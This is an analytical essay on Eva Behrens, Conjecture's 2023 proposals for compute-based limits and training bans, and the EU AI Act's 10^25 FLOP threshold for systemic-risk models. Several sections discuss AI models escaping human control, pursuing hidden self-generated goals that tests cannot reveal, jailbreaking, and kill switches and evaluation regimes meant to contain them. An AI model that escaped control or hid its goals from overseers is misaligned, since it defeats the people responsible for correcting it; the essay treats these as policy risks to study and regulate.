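# Eva Behrens's proposals for frontier AI models in the EU AI Act

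## Eva Behrens, Conjecture and the 2023 negotiations

Eva Behrens is a policy researcher who works on the international regulation of advanced AI. In 2023, while the EU institutions negotiated the final text of the AI Act, she reportedly wrote recommendations to EU policymakers for Conjecture, a London AI safety company. The recommendations reportedly included limits on general-purpose and foundation models, the large, adaptable models behind products such as ChatGPT. Their text does not appear to be public, so the wording and her exact role are unconfirmed.

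The closest document under her own name dates from May 2024, when governments met in South Korea for the second AI Safety Summit. In *Policy Recommendations for the South Korea AI Safety Summit*, Behrens, Janků and colleagues (2024) urged those governments to prohibit "long-term planning agents", meaning AI systems that devise and carry out multi-step strategies, until developers could prove them safe. They also urged governments to class any model trained with 10^25 or more calculations as high-risk and to stop developers from open-sourcing such models. The briefing addressed summit governments, not the EU, and appeared after the EU had agreed its own rules, so it is only weak evidence of what Behrens had written for Conjecture the year before.

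### Behrens's career

Behrens came to AI from industrial and economic policy. Her Centre for Future Generations staff biography, *Eva Behrens*, lists degrees in mechanical engineering and China studies, a master's in policy and innovation from University College London, strategic foresight work with the OECD, and work on technology and trade at the Federation of German Industries. She then became a Policy Fellow at the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, where her subject was AI policy in Europe, according to her author page, *Eva Behrens*. In an interview published there, *5 Q's for Emre Kazim, COO and Co-Founder of Holistic AI*, she asked Kazim, whose company audits algorithms, what part private auditors would play once governments began to regulate AI. He thought the answer was some years off because the field had no accepted best practice yet.

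Her next employer was the Centre for Future Generations, which then went by the initials ICFG and published the 2024 briefing. *Eva Behrens*, a profile in the business directory The Org, gives June 2023 as her start date there, but it also lists a fellowship at Entrepreneur First that began in January 2023 as current, so its dates should be treated with some caution. Neither the directory nor the Centre's biography of her mentions Conjecture. The only dated link between her and the company is Conjecture's *Priorities for the UK Foundation Models Taskforce* (2023), a paper of 21 July that advised a new British government body. Its last line thanks Behrens, among others, for feedback. Companies thank both outsiders and colleagues for feedback, so the line shows that she was in touch with Conjecture's policy people that summer, but not whether she worked for them.

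### Why Conjecture feared extinction

Connor Leahy, who had earlier co-founded the open-source AI collective EleutherAI, founded Conjecture to pursue its own technical approach. Longterm Wiki's *Conjecture* describes this approach, "Cognitive Emulation", as building AI that people can interpret from the ground up instead of trying to make large language models safe. Limits on the largest training runs would probably have hurt Conjecture's competitors more than Conjecture. A policymaker could fairly consider this, but it doesn't affect whether the argument for limits is correct.

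That argument starts from Conjecture's claim that frontier AI development (work on the most capable current general-purpose models) aims to build autonomous, superhuman, general agents that make their own plans and act in the real world, with better chatbots as a by-product. Yet nobody fully understands how these systems work, where their limits lie or how to control them. If both points hold, a developer who reaches the goal will have built something that outperforms people and that nobody can reliably stop.

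The July paper gives much less space to the step from there to extinction, which it mentions only in a proposed questionnaire where each frontier company would estimate the risk that its own AI causes human extinction. Extinction is the main subject of *Taking control* (October 2023), by Andrea Miotti, of Conjecture and the campaign group Control AI, and Akash Wasil. It also argues for urgency by quoting Yoshua Bengio and Daniel Privitera, who wrote that many leading experts expected AI of human level or above possibly before 2030.

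Conjecture wanted to reverse the burden of proof by barring training beyond a set size until somebody had a credible plan for controlling the resulting model. The alternative is to accept that nobody fully understands today's models but expect developers to learn control as they go, as engineers have done with other dangerous machines. Behrens and colleagues later made an argument similar to Conjecture's. They feared that planning agents would form goals of their own that existing tests can neither document nor predict, so they wanted the safety measures to come before the technology.

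### Foundation models, compute and the trilogue

"Foundation model" was the usual term in 2023 for a large model that a developer trains on broad data and other companies adapt to many tasks. The final Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model" instead. For example, a bank's customer-service bot and a recruiter's screening tool might both run on OpenAI's GPT-4, though neither the bank nor the recruiter helped train it.

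Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Behrens and colleagues explain that it appeals to regulators because it is measurable and the most capable models need far more of it than other AI, so a rule based on compute can apply to only a handful of models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) distinguishes such rules from limits on possessing computing infrastructure, which a company can use to run finished models as well as to train new ones.

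However, compute measures the effort that goes into training a model, which is only an indirect sign of its danger. *Training Compute Thresholds* cites a 2024 critique by Sara Hooker, who questioned whether compute is a good proxy for risk at all and warned that thresholds may soon go out of date. Better algorithms let developers get the same ability from fewer calculations. Behrens and colleagues asked governments to lower the threshold periodically to account for this, but doing so would not make compute a better proxy for risk.

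The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes EU laws. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each decide on their own version. The three then negotiate a single text in private meetings called trilogues.

### From the 2021 draft to the deal of December 2023

The Commission published its draft AI Act in April 2021. Connor Dunlop of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, described it in Tech Policy Press' *The EU AI Act Enters Final Negotiations* as product safety legislation. Much of the later trouble came from this approach. The draft set duties according to a product's purpose, with strict ones for software that screens job applicants and hardly any for a spam filter, but a foundation model has no single purpose. This looked like a minor gap until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *General-purpose AI regulation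 and the European Union AI Act* recounts that the boom in "general-purpose" and "generative" systems came when legislators were already deep in discussion of the 2021 text.

In June 2023, Parliament tried to close the gap by adding Article 28b to its version of the Act. The article put duties on the developers of foundation models themselves, who would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, document the model, and register it in an EU database. These duties applied to foundation models of any size.

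By October the negotiators were discussing tiers instead, with lighter duties for most models and heavier ones for the most powerful. Spain held the Council's rotating presidency, so it negotiated for the member states. Between 4 and 12 October, it asked the other governments about possible compromises, according to a Council of the EU (2023) paper for the 24 October trilogue. Earlier talks on which uses of AI should count as high-risk had ended without agreement, so foundation models were not the only unresolved issue.

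In *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), Google objected that the concepts separating the tiers lacked clear definitions, and that in such a young field the thresholds might not be the best proxies for risk. It asked negotiators to reject the tier for "general purpose systems at scale". Google had an obvious interest in the matter, but Hooker independently raised the same objection about proxies the following year.

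The law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models*, describes a compromise text from the negotiations that shows what the upper tier might involve. Under this text, the Commission could have required access to a foundation model to investigate its provider. For "high-impact" models, the Commission would also have had to use adversarial evaluations, in which a "red team" plays the attacker and looks for weaknesses. If it found a violation, it could have ordered the provider to comply or imposed sanctions.

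The talks then stalled. Verfassungsblog's *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) reports that Germany, France and Italy refused to accept tighter regulation of foundation models at a meeting on 10 November. The three governments issued a joint paper on 20 November. According to Kelly's *European AI startups risk being “regulated out of existence”*, it called for "mandatory self-regulation" through voluntary codes of conduct, which is hard to make sense of as law. Its principle was to regulate how people use AI rather than the underlying technology. DigitalEurope, an industry association, welcomed the paper, arguing that the Act had always been about high-risk uses.

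Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral AI, made this case concisely in a statement that Willison (2023) reproduced on 16 November. Mensch compared a foundation model to the programming language C. People write malware in C, and governments respond by banning malware and strengthening networks rather than by regulating C. He saw a language model as a more abstract tool for programming computers, and thought nothing in its behaviour called for a different kind of law. Mistral, a young company, also complained loudly about the cost of compliance.

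The comparison works well for ordinary harms. If a recruiter's tool discriminates, it makes sense to hold the recruiter and the tool's maker responsible, as Mensch suggests. The comparison works less well when the problem is in the model itself. C does nothing until a programmer writes something in it, whereas a foundation model leaves training with abilities that its developer may not have discovered, and a small company that builds on the model can do little about them. The Centre for Future Generations' *Europe’s imperative to shape a safe AI future*, an unsigned essay from Behrens's institute, compared regulating only applications to inspecting single rooms while ignoring the design of the building. If Conjecture was right that the danger begins during training, a law about uses would come too late, because the model has no users at that point.

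The Centre's essay also used cost as an argument for regulating foundation models. It argued that if their developers were exempt, the duties would fall on the many smaller businesses that build on those models. It cited support from groups representing over 45,000 small and medium-sized digital companies. The essay also called it odd for European governments to lighten the rules for foundation models while Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha were still struggling against mostly American rivals, who would benefit from the same exemption.

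The negotiators had set a deadline of 6 December, with elections to the European Parliament due the next year. On 1 December, Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre that studies foundation models, mapped the positions. Parliament insisted on binding requirements. The Commission had proposed two tiers, and the Spanish presidency, which was negotiating for the Council, was pushing for the same. France, Germany and Italy, three of the Council's largest members, opposed this and held out for self-regulation with minimal requirements. A second paper by the Council of the EU (2023) listed twelve topics, including foundation models, still to settle at the fifth trilogue session.

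The institutions reached a political agreement on 8 December. It kept binding duties for general-purpose models and added stricter ones for the most capable, so France, Germany and Italy had lost on the main point. Two days later, in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, the legal scholar Hacker (2023) called the agreement extremely important and congratulated the lawmakers who had held firm, but criticised several parts of it, including the rules on foundation models and the treatment of open-source AI.

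### What other safety groups asked for

Several organisations wanted the EU to regulate the most capable models because of catastrophic risk, and Conjecture went the furthest. The Future of Life Institute, by comparison, worked with the ordinary tools of product law in Brussels, although in March 2023 it had published the open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Its position paper, sent to the trilogue negotiators in July, covers how to define general-purpose AI, how to divide duties along the chain from the model's developer to the final user, and when an outside body should check that a system conforms to the law (Future of Life Institute, 2023).

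The Future of Life Institute's tone hardened during the November deadlock. Its *Protect the EU AI Act* called the exemption of foundation models a "dangerous misstep" and argued that controls have to begin with the developer, because no other product can deceive its users autonomously. The institute considered codes of conduct and model cards (short public descriptions of a model) weak substitutes for mandatory rules. But it was defending the compromises already proposed, which it thought balanced innovation and safety well enough.

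RCG, a science-policy organisation whose initials stand for "global catastrophic risks" in Spanish, took a position closer to Conjecture's. Both wanted a compute threshold and outside scrutiny of models above it. RCG offered negotiators draft text for the Act that defined a "frontier model" as a highly capable foundation model whose training compute exceeded a threshold set by a benchmarking authority. The text would also have required third-party evaluations of these models and set up an independent AI Office. RCG opposed an exemption for open-source models.

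RCG and Conjecture disagreed about the largest models. Under RCG's rules, a developer could train a model of any size if it accepted the evaluations. Conjecture wanted a second, higher threshold above which governments would prohibit training by default. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal that Miotti wrote with Jason Hausenloy and Claire Dennis in October, went further and would have made advanced AI development illegal everywhere except in one international facility. The governments and Parliament were debating what obligations to the public developers should have for the models they train, and none of the institutions' main positions that Stanford CRFM described on 1 December included a ban on training.

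## Conjecture's case for limits on training

Behrens's own text is missing, and LessWrong's *Conjecture (org)*, an index of forum posts about the company, has nothing on the AI Act. The fullest account of what Conjecture wanted is therefore its July 2023 paper for Britain's Foundation Models Taskforce, which had £100 million to spend on AI safety. The paper sets out Conjecture's proposals but does not show which of them, if any, Behrens took to Brussels.

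### How the scheme would work

Conjecture proposed two limits on the size of a training run, the weeks or months of computation that produce a model. It measured both in FLOP but gave no figure for either. Government oversight would become mandatory at the lower limit, the Frontier Threshold, and the government would prohibit runs by default at the higher limit, the Horizon Threshold. Other regulators would remain responsible for runs below the Frontier Threshold, which Conjecture expected to include the vast majority of AI research.

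Suppose the government had set the Frontier Threshold at 10^25 FLOP and the Horizon Threshold at 10^26, and a London company plans a training run of 4 × 10^25. The company would first have to register the run. Conjecture wanted to make registration a condition of operating in the UK for any run above a certain size, so that officials would know about it before it began. Officials could also ask cloud providers, which rent out the chips, how much computing power each customer was using. If the company had rented enough chips for a run ten times larger than the one it registered, officials might notice.

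The next step is a risk assessment, because there is no model to test yet. The paper doesn't specify whether the company or the Taskforce would carry it out. The Taskforce would also audit the company's development procedures, research practices and plans for the run.

Once training starts, developers save copies of the model, known as checkpoints, at intervals. Under the scheme, the run could continue only if each tested checkpoint passed. Suppose the London company saves one every 10^25 FLOP. The first two pass, but testers find that the third can plan and carry out a break-in to a computer network, so the Taskforce ends the run with a quarter of the computation left.

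Conjecture was less clear than it should have been about whether the Taskforce could stop a training run. In one passage it wanted the Taskforce to commit to terminating runs that failed certain tests, but in another it asked only for a statutory ability to "request" a halt, which a company could refuse. The rest of the argument makes sense only if the Taskforce can order a halt.

A run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP would never get as far as testing. Conjecture thought the government might lower both thresholds as algorithms improved, or relax the ban once there were credible plans for control. But it didn't say who would judge a plan or what would make one credible, so the ban could become permanent or a mere formality depending on how strict the judge was.

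### The limits of testing

Conjecture's first argument against letting companies train whatever models they like and test them afterwards was that tests can reveal a dangerous ability but can't show that a model has none. Evaluators look for dangerous abilities mainly by prompting a model repeatedly in different ways. If it explains how to make a pathogen more infectious, they know it has that ability, but if it doesn't, they know only that their prompts didn't bring the ability out in the one setting they tried.

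A model can pass every test and still fail often in use. Suppose evaluators try n prompts, picked at random from those that users might send, and none produces the dangerous behaviour. If a fraction p of all such prompts would produce it, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)^n, which drops below 5% once p is more than about 3/n. After 10,000 clean prompts, the evaluators can be fairly confident that p is below 3 in 10,000, but a service that handles a million prompts a day could still fail about 300 times a day. Malicious users could cause more failures, because they don't pick their prompts at random.

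In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil added that evaluators would need complete lists of dangerous scenarios and dangerous abilities, and an accurate test for each. They pointed out that nobody has any of these, and that people often discover what a model can do long after millions have started using it. The problem has persisted since 2023. *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026* (2026), a report on a March conference of policymakers and researchers in Washington, lists evaluations among the tools for governing AI that are failing to keep pace.

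Conjecture was right about the logic, but the same logic applies to medicines. A trial with 10,000 patients can't rule out a side effect that strikes one person in a million. Regulators approve the drug anyway and watch for side effects, which works because they can withdraw the drug and because it harms only the people who take it. They couldn't withdraw an AI that had escaped human control, and the harm wouldn't be limited to its users. So the limits of testing justify a ban only for someone who already thinks such a disaster is reasonably likely.

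The argument also doesn't fully fit the scheme. Tests on checkpoints can miss the same abilities as tests on finished models, yet a run between the two thresholds could continue if its checkpoints passed. To justify banning only the largest runs, Conjecture must also assume that the abilities testers miss become more dangerous as runs get bigger. *Training Compute Thresholds* supports this in general, since it finds that compute correlates with capability and risk, but that correlation doesn't establish where a government should put the Horizon Threshold.

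### Stopping training or stopping release

Conjecture's second argument was that if a model fails its tests and the law forbids only its release, the developer still has the finished model. An employee could leak it, an adversary could steal it, and the company could use it internally or release it in another country. Conjecture called tests without the power to stop training a policy "with no teeth".

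This is the better of the two arguments, because it doesn't depend on extreme assumptions about AI. A trained model is a set of files, and nobody can recall a copy once it has spread. Good security makes theft harder, but it doesn't stop a company from using the model for its own research, which a law about release doesn't cover.

However, if the run were halted, the London company would still hold its third checkpoint, with 3 × 10^25 FLOP of training and a demonstrated ability to break into networks. Conjecture didn't require companies to delete such checkpoints or lock them away. Stopping a run halfway therefore only reduces the danger, and avoiding it altogether requires a ban that applies before training starts.

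Such a ban would prevent whatever good the larger models would have done. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, supported more government oversight but also described the potential of foundation models in education, medicine and scientific research. *Taking control* partly answers this by arguing that most AI research with concrete uses, such as cancer detection, doesn't involve building ever larger general systems. That is fair for a program that reads scans, but it doesn't address benefits that come from a model's generality, the same property that worried Conjecture.

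How much this drawback matters depends on the length of the ban and the odds of catastrophe. Miotti and Wasil quoted Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at around 10–25%. At those odds, a delay of several years seems a small sacrifice. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million would reasonably consider the same delay a terrible waste, for instance if it held up new medicines. There are no past cases that could settle which estimate is right.

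A ban in one country moves training to another, which is the harder objection for Conjecture to answer. *Taking control* acknowledges that American companies develop the most advanced systems, and a British ban would not have stopped them from training models in the United States. Britain could have kept the resulting models off its market, and the EU could have done so more forcefully because its market is much larger. But that would have been a ban on release, with all the weaknesses Conjecture had listed. If the danger is human extinction, people in Britain would also face it wherever the model was trained.

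By Conjecture's own reasoning, a national ban achieves little unless other countries follow. The July paper proposes an international solution, a "CERN for AI" modelled on the European physics laboratory. Research on powerful, autonomous systems would move from private companies to a highly secure facility under multinational supervision. Conjecture wanted the Taskforce to help create it, but didn't explain how governments would get from a British rule to a worldwide one.

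### The global cap

Three months later, Miotti and Wasil tried to explain this in *Taking control*, which they wrote for the governments about to meet at Bletchley Park, in England, for the first AI Safety Summit. The paper keeps the two thresholds but renames them and applies them worldwide. Below a "danger threshold", developers could carry on as before. Above it, they would have to convince regulators that the risk of extinction was acceptably low. Above a "moratorium threshold", only the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), the paper's version of the CERN for AI, could develop anything. MAGIC would also revise the thresholds.

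Miotti and Wasil suggested a moratorium threshold of 10^24 FLOP, which they described as around the size of ChatGPT. This was very strict, at a tenth of the 10^25 FLOP that the EU later adopted, so every model that exceeds the EU's threshold would have been illegal to train outside MAGIC. They also reversed the two risks when explaining the figure, warning that a threshold set too low could let someone build human-level AI outside the consortium, while one set too high would delay safe work.

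The middle tier would be a ban until somebody finds out how to provide the proof of safety it demands. Miotti and Wasil gave examples of what a company might have to show: that it understands how its system reaches conclusions, that it is aware of every fact stored in the model, and that "jailbreaking" the model (tricking it into ignoring its restrictions) would cost more than $100,000. Their precedent was nuclear power, where the American regulator sets a numerical limit on the added risk of cancer for people who live near a reactor. Engineers can work out the odds of a reactor accident because they know roughly how often pumps and valves fail. Miotti and Wasil admitted that AI experts do not know how to show safety in this sense, and they gave no figure for the danger threshold, where the ban would start.

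Miotti and Wasil proposed that one major country, the United States or Britain, start by capping training at home. That country would also build a "kill switch", a register of large runs and direct lines to developers and cloud providers, so that officials could quickly stop a run or withdraw a model. Officials would hold regular drills. In one example, they imagine that a new prompting trick lets ChatGPT users commit dangerous cyberattacks, and they get OpenAI to take the service offline for a few minutes. The country would then draft a treaty and present it at a second summit, six months after Bletchley. Miotti and Wasil hoped that most major AI powers would sign within a year. Countries that refused would face sanctions and lose access to advanced chips, while members would share MAGIC's expertise.

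If every country with enough chips signed, companies could not avoid the limits by moving their training abroad. Miotti and Wasil thought governments could check compliance, because only a few data centres were powerful enough for the most advanced AI. Getting them all to sign would be difficult. The first country would have to stop its own companies while its rivals carried on, and a government that saw advanced AI as a decisive military advantage might accept the sanctions rather than sign. MAGIC would also continue the dangerous research. Having no competitors would let it work slowly, which is a real advantage, but a serious mistake there could be just as deadly as one at a company.

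### The briefing for the Seoul summit

The second summit took place in May 2024, about when Miotti and Wasil had wanted it. The Centre for Future Generations published a briefing for it. The web version lists only Behrens's three colleagues as authors, but the PDF lists her first and as the contact, so she was probably the lead author.

Behrens and colleagues wanted to ban long-term planning agents of any size rather than cap compute. Under their definition, such an agent acts partly on goals that it generates itself and that its creators can't see. The ban would last until developers knew how to make such agents understandable, transparent and fully controllable. This condition is stricter than the "credible plans" Conjecture had asked for. They also wrote that the ban would not undermine the future benefits of planning agents, though it would at least postpone them.

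A ban by type fits the actual worry better than a ban by size, which would also cover a huge model that only translates documents. But a ban by type is much harder to enforce. The briefing cites Devin, an AI system that writes software autonomously, as a recent breakthrough. Devin carries out plans with many steps, but whether it is a long-term planning agent depends on whether it has hidden goals of its own, which Behrens and colleagues conceded current tests can't reliably reveal. A regulator would have to decide this before the system existed. FLOP is a crude measure, but a regulator can calculate it from a company's plans.

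The other prohibition that Behrens and colleagues proposed does depend on scale, since it covers open-sourcing only models trained with 10^25 FLOP or more. They argued that training such a model takes a lot of money and expertise, but that misusing it, for example for bioweapons, cyberattacks or persuasion, can be cheap once anyone can download it. This is close to Conjecture's point about leaks, because an open release has the same result as a leak, except that the developer intends it.

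Behrens and colleagues expected the threshold to do little harm, because most research that relies on open models uses smaller ones and only a "small number" of models would cross the line. That was reasonable in 2024 but will probably not stay true. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Behrens and colleagues partly addressed this in a note on the web version of the briefing, where they wrote that governments should raise the threshold once models above it are considered safe. In the main text, they wrote that governments must lower it as algorithms and hardware improve. The two instructions have different reasons and don't strictly conflict, but the briefing gives no rule for which takes priority when a government follows both.

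At the summit, ten governments and the EU signed a declaration on international cooperation, and the participating governments agreed to launch a network of AI safety institutes, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The summit did not produce a treaty or a ban. *Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements* reports that a group of companies promised to stop developing any model that they judged to have passed a risk threshold if they could not mitigate the risk. Conjecture had asked for development to stop, but this promise lets each company decide when to do so. Miotti and Wasil had rejected voluntary commitments for this reason.

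The Centre for Future Generations, then abbreviated ICFG, also thought the EU had more to do. Its *Advanced AI Technical State of Play*, written after the European Parliament had approved the AI Act, noted that AI companies were increasing their compute budgets more than fourfold each year. It warned that the Act might be insufficient for models that could arrive as soon as the following year, and called for stronger measures based on compute.

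## Which models face the strictest rules

The AI Act sets one compute threshold, 10^25 FLOP, for its strictest rules on general-purpose models. It normally classifies models above the threshold as having "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models, and gives their developers extra duties. The European Commission's examples of such harm include chemical and biological attacks, large-scale cyberattacks and models escaping human control, the danger that most worried Conjecture.

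### How the Act classifies a model

Under the current law, a model belongs to the class if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent, according to the European Commission's online copy of *Article 51*. The Act's preamble, in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed what the most advanced general-purpose models can do.

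Applying this relative definition means comparing a model with its rivals, and developers and officials could argue for months about which benchmarks to use. The law avoids much of this argument by presuming that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities. The burden of proof is then on the developer, not the Commission, to show that the model is an exception. Conjecture wanted developers to bear the burden of proof too, but under the Act a developer who fails to meet it can still train and sell the model, with extra duties.

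Under Article 52 of the Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that the model will meet it. Developers plan their computing budgets in advance, so the two weeks can start before training does. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, proposed that developers notify the Commission when they commit resources to the main training run. (Lennart Heim, who worked on the study, also wrote a 2024 paper of the same title with Leonie Koessler.) Notification at that point would look a lot like the registration that Conjecture wanted, except that the developer wouldn't need approval to go ahead.

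A developer who wants to rebut the presumption must send arguments with the notification showing that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines require the developer to base these arguments on the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission also says it may accept a rebuttal if the model is not among the most advanced. That could become a large exception. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026 may be far behind the best ones, which would give its developer, and the developers of many similar models, a decent case.

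The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Annex XIII of the Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the criteria the Commission must consider. They include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the compute used for training (or the cost, time or energy it took), and whether the model handles images and other media as well as text. They also include the model's benchmark results and its reach in the market. A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation, but only after six months and with new reasons.

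The Commission has to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. No list appears to be public yet, so outsiders can't easily tell which developers have notified the Commission or whether any has successfully contested the classification. The classification is already in use. On 24 August 2026 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, sent developers its first formal requests for information. Developers of systemic-risk models got additional questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

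### Calculating a model's compute

Anyone who knows two numbers can estimate a model's training compute with a rule of thumb:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and word fragments it trains on. For each token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. It then does about twice as much work to calculate how each parameter should change, for a total of about six operations per parameter.

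Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, training took 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the threshold. The research institute Epoch AI gives the same figure, but it also worked from the parameter count and dataset size, so the match is better evidence for the inputs than for the rule of thumb.

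DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, is at about a third of the threshold. Its "mixture of experts" design uses only part of the model for each token, so only the active parameters, about 37 billion, count towards the calculation. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The Act therefore doesn't presume that DeepSeek-V3 has high-impact capabilities, although the Commission could still designate it. The global cap of 10^24 FLOP that Miotti and Wasil suggested would have made it illegal to train DeepSeek-V3 outside MAGIC.

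The larger difference from Conjecture's scheme is that the Act doesn't make training illegal at any amount of compute. The company in the earlier example, which plans a run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP, has to notify the Commission and carry out the extra duties if it wants to offer the model in the EU. A company that plans a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP has to do the same, whereas a Horizon Threshold of 10^26 would have prohibited that run by default.

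The Commission has stronger powers over individual models. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents in 2026, spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. But the size of a training run alone doesn't trigger a recall.

### Google's objection and the case for a first filter

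In October 2023, Google criticized the use of proxies, including compute. It accepted that larger models were generally more capable at the time, but argued that this holds only while the design, training algorithm and data stay the same, and developers constantly change all three. Small models such as Mistral 7B had already performed surprisingly well. Google also argued that a compute threshold treats two models with equal compute alike, even if one developer checks the data carefully and keeps testing the model while the other does neither. Google preferred performance tests, which it compared to crash tests for cars.

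The example of the two developers is weaker than it looks. If the threshold only decides which models need testing, it doesn't have to tell the careful developer from the careless one, because the tests are supposed to do that. The crash-test comparison is also flawed, because a crash test needs a car, and before training there is no model to test. Google admitted that suitable benchmarks were not yet established. Google's point about small models and changing methods has held up much better.

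Heim and Koessler argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* for using compute as an "initial filter." They agreed with Google that compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. They also agreed that capability evaluations are a better guide, but these are harder to carry out and come too late to decide which models officials should examine. Cloud providers can check a developer's compute figure without seeing its trade secrets. A developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold will generally end up with a less capable model, which reduces the benefit of evasion.

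More compute also costs more money, so a compute threshold keeps small companies out of the strictest rules. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. Reaching the threshold of 10^25 operations would take about 5,300 of these chips ten weeks at that speed, so a start-up with a few dozen won't cross it by accident. Real training runs would take longer because they don't reach full speed.

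This defence fits the Act better than it fits Conjecture's scheme. Heim and Koessler thought that compute alone should generally not determine which safety measures a developer must take, and that regulators should be able to lift precautionary measures that turn out to be unnecessary. If a filter covers a harmless model by mistake, the developer loses time and money on evaluations, but a mistaken ban stops the model from being built, so nobody finds out that it was harmless. Conjecture could answer that tests can't show a model to be safe anyway, so somebody has to rely on a crude measure. That answer is consistent, but it requires much more confidence than the Act does that compute indicates danger.

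### Why the link to capability has weakened

Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. When the EU drafted the Act, this stage made up 90–99% of training compute, according to a 2025 article by Epoch AI and members of Google DeepMind's policy newsletter. They argue that compute has since become a less reliable guide to what a model can do. Google DeepMind has an interest in the question, but the article's evidence is fairly strong.

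Much of the change comes from reasoning training, which teaches a finished language model to work through problems at length. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. Epoch AI thinks o1 was built on GPT-4o with probably less than 10% more training compute, though OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. Part of the gain also came from running o1 for longer on each question. This use-time compute doesn't count towards a training threshold.

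DeepSeek is a clearer case because it published more. It trained its reasoning model R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3, using about a fifth as much compute as V3's pre-training, and the model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71%. Adding that compute to the earlier estimate gives about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the model improved this much while staying below half of the EU threshold.

Another problem is distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher". The student picks up much of the teacher's ability with far less compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. Epoch AI found that rules usually count the compute used to train the student and ignore the teacher's. A company could therefore train one enormous model above the threshold, then sell small models that are nearly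 as capable but whose own training falls far below it. Tools also add ability without further training. Claude Code, for instance, makes Anthropic's model a much better programmer by giving it access to files and other software.

The Act's preamble deals with some of this by including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (text that other models write for training) in the total. Heim and Koessler had argued in 2024 that counting fine-tuning was impractical and made little difference, since it usually came to around 1% of pre-training compute. In a Joint Research Centre study a year later, Heim and other researchers recommended counting all computation that directly contributes to changes in the model's parameters, unless there was a clear reason to leave some out. They remarked that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier, which suggests that a measurement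 method written into law could soon be out of date.

The Joint Research Centre study agreed that the link between pre-training compute and capability had weakened, but called compute the best proxy available before a model's release. Epoch AI also did not call for ending thresholds, because the most advanced abilities will probably keep appearing first in the models with the most compute. This reasoning seems right for identifying frontier models, but it is less reliable for identifying dangerous ones, since a distilled copy of last year's best model could be dangerous without being near the frontier.

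### How many models are above the line

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly known models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, in a list that runs to about mid-2025. Another 22 might be above that threshold. Many developers don't publish their compute figures, so Epoch AI estimated some from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Two of the 33 models are from Mistral, whose head had argued that foundation models needed no special law. One of them, Mistral Large, is estimated at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so even a modest overestimate would mean it is actually below the threshold.

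The list covers models worldwide, including some that their developers may never have offered in the EU, so it isn't a count of the models that the Act covers. It is also out of date. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected around 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. At most ten or so of the 33 listed models could have been that large, which leaves at least 23 or so between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. If the middle projection has held, adding these to the projected 30 puts more than 50 models above 10^25 FLOP by now.

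The threshold hasn't changed. In 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which dealt with problems such as missing technical standards, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an overview updated in October 2026. The European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 includes those amendments and still gives 10^25 FLOP, and there is no sign of a change since. But training runs have grown. GPT-4, from 2023, used about twice the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or fifty times the threshold.

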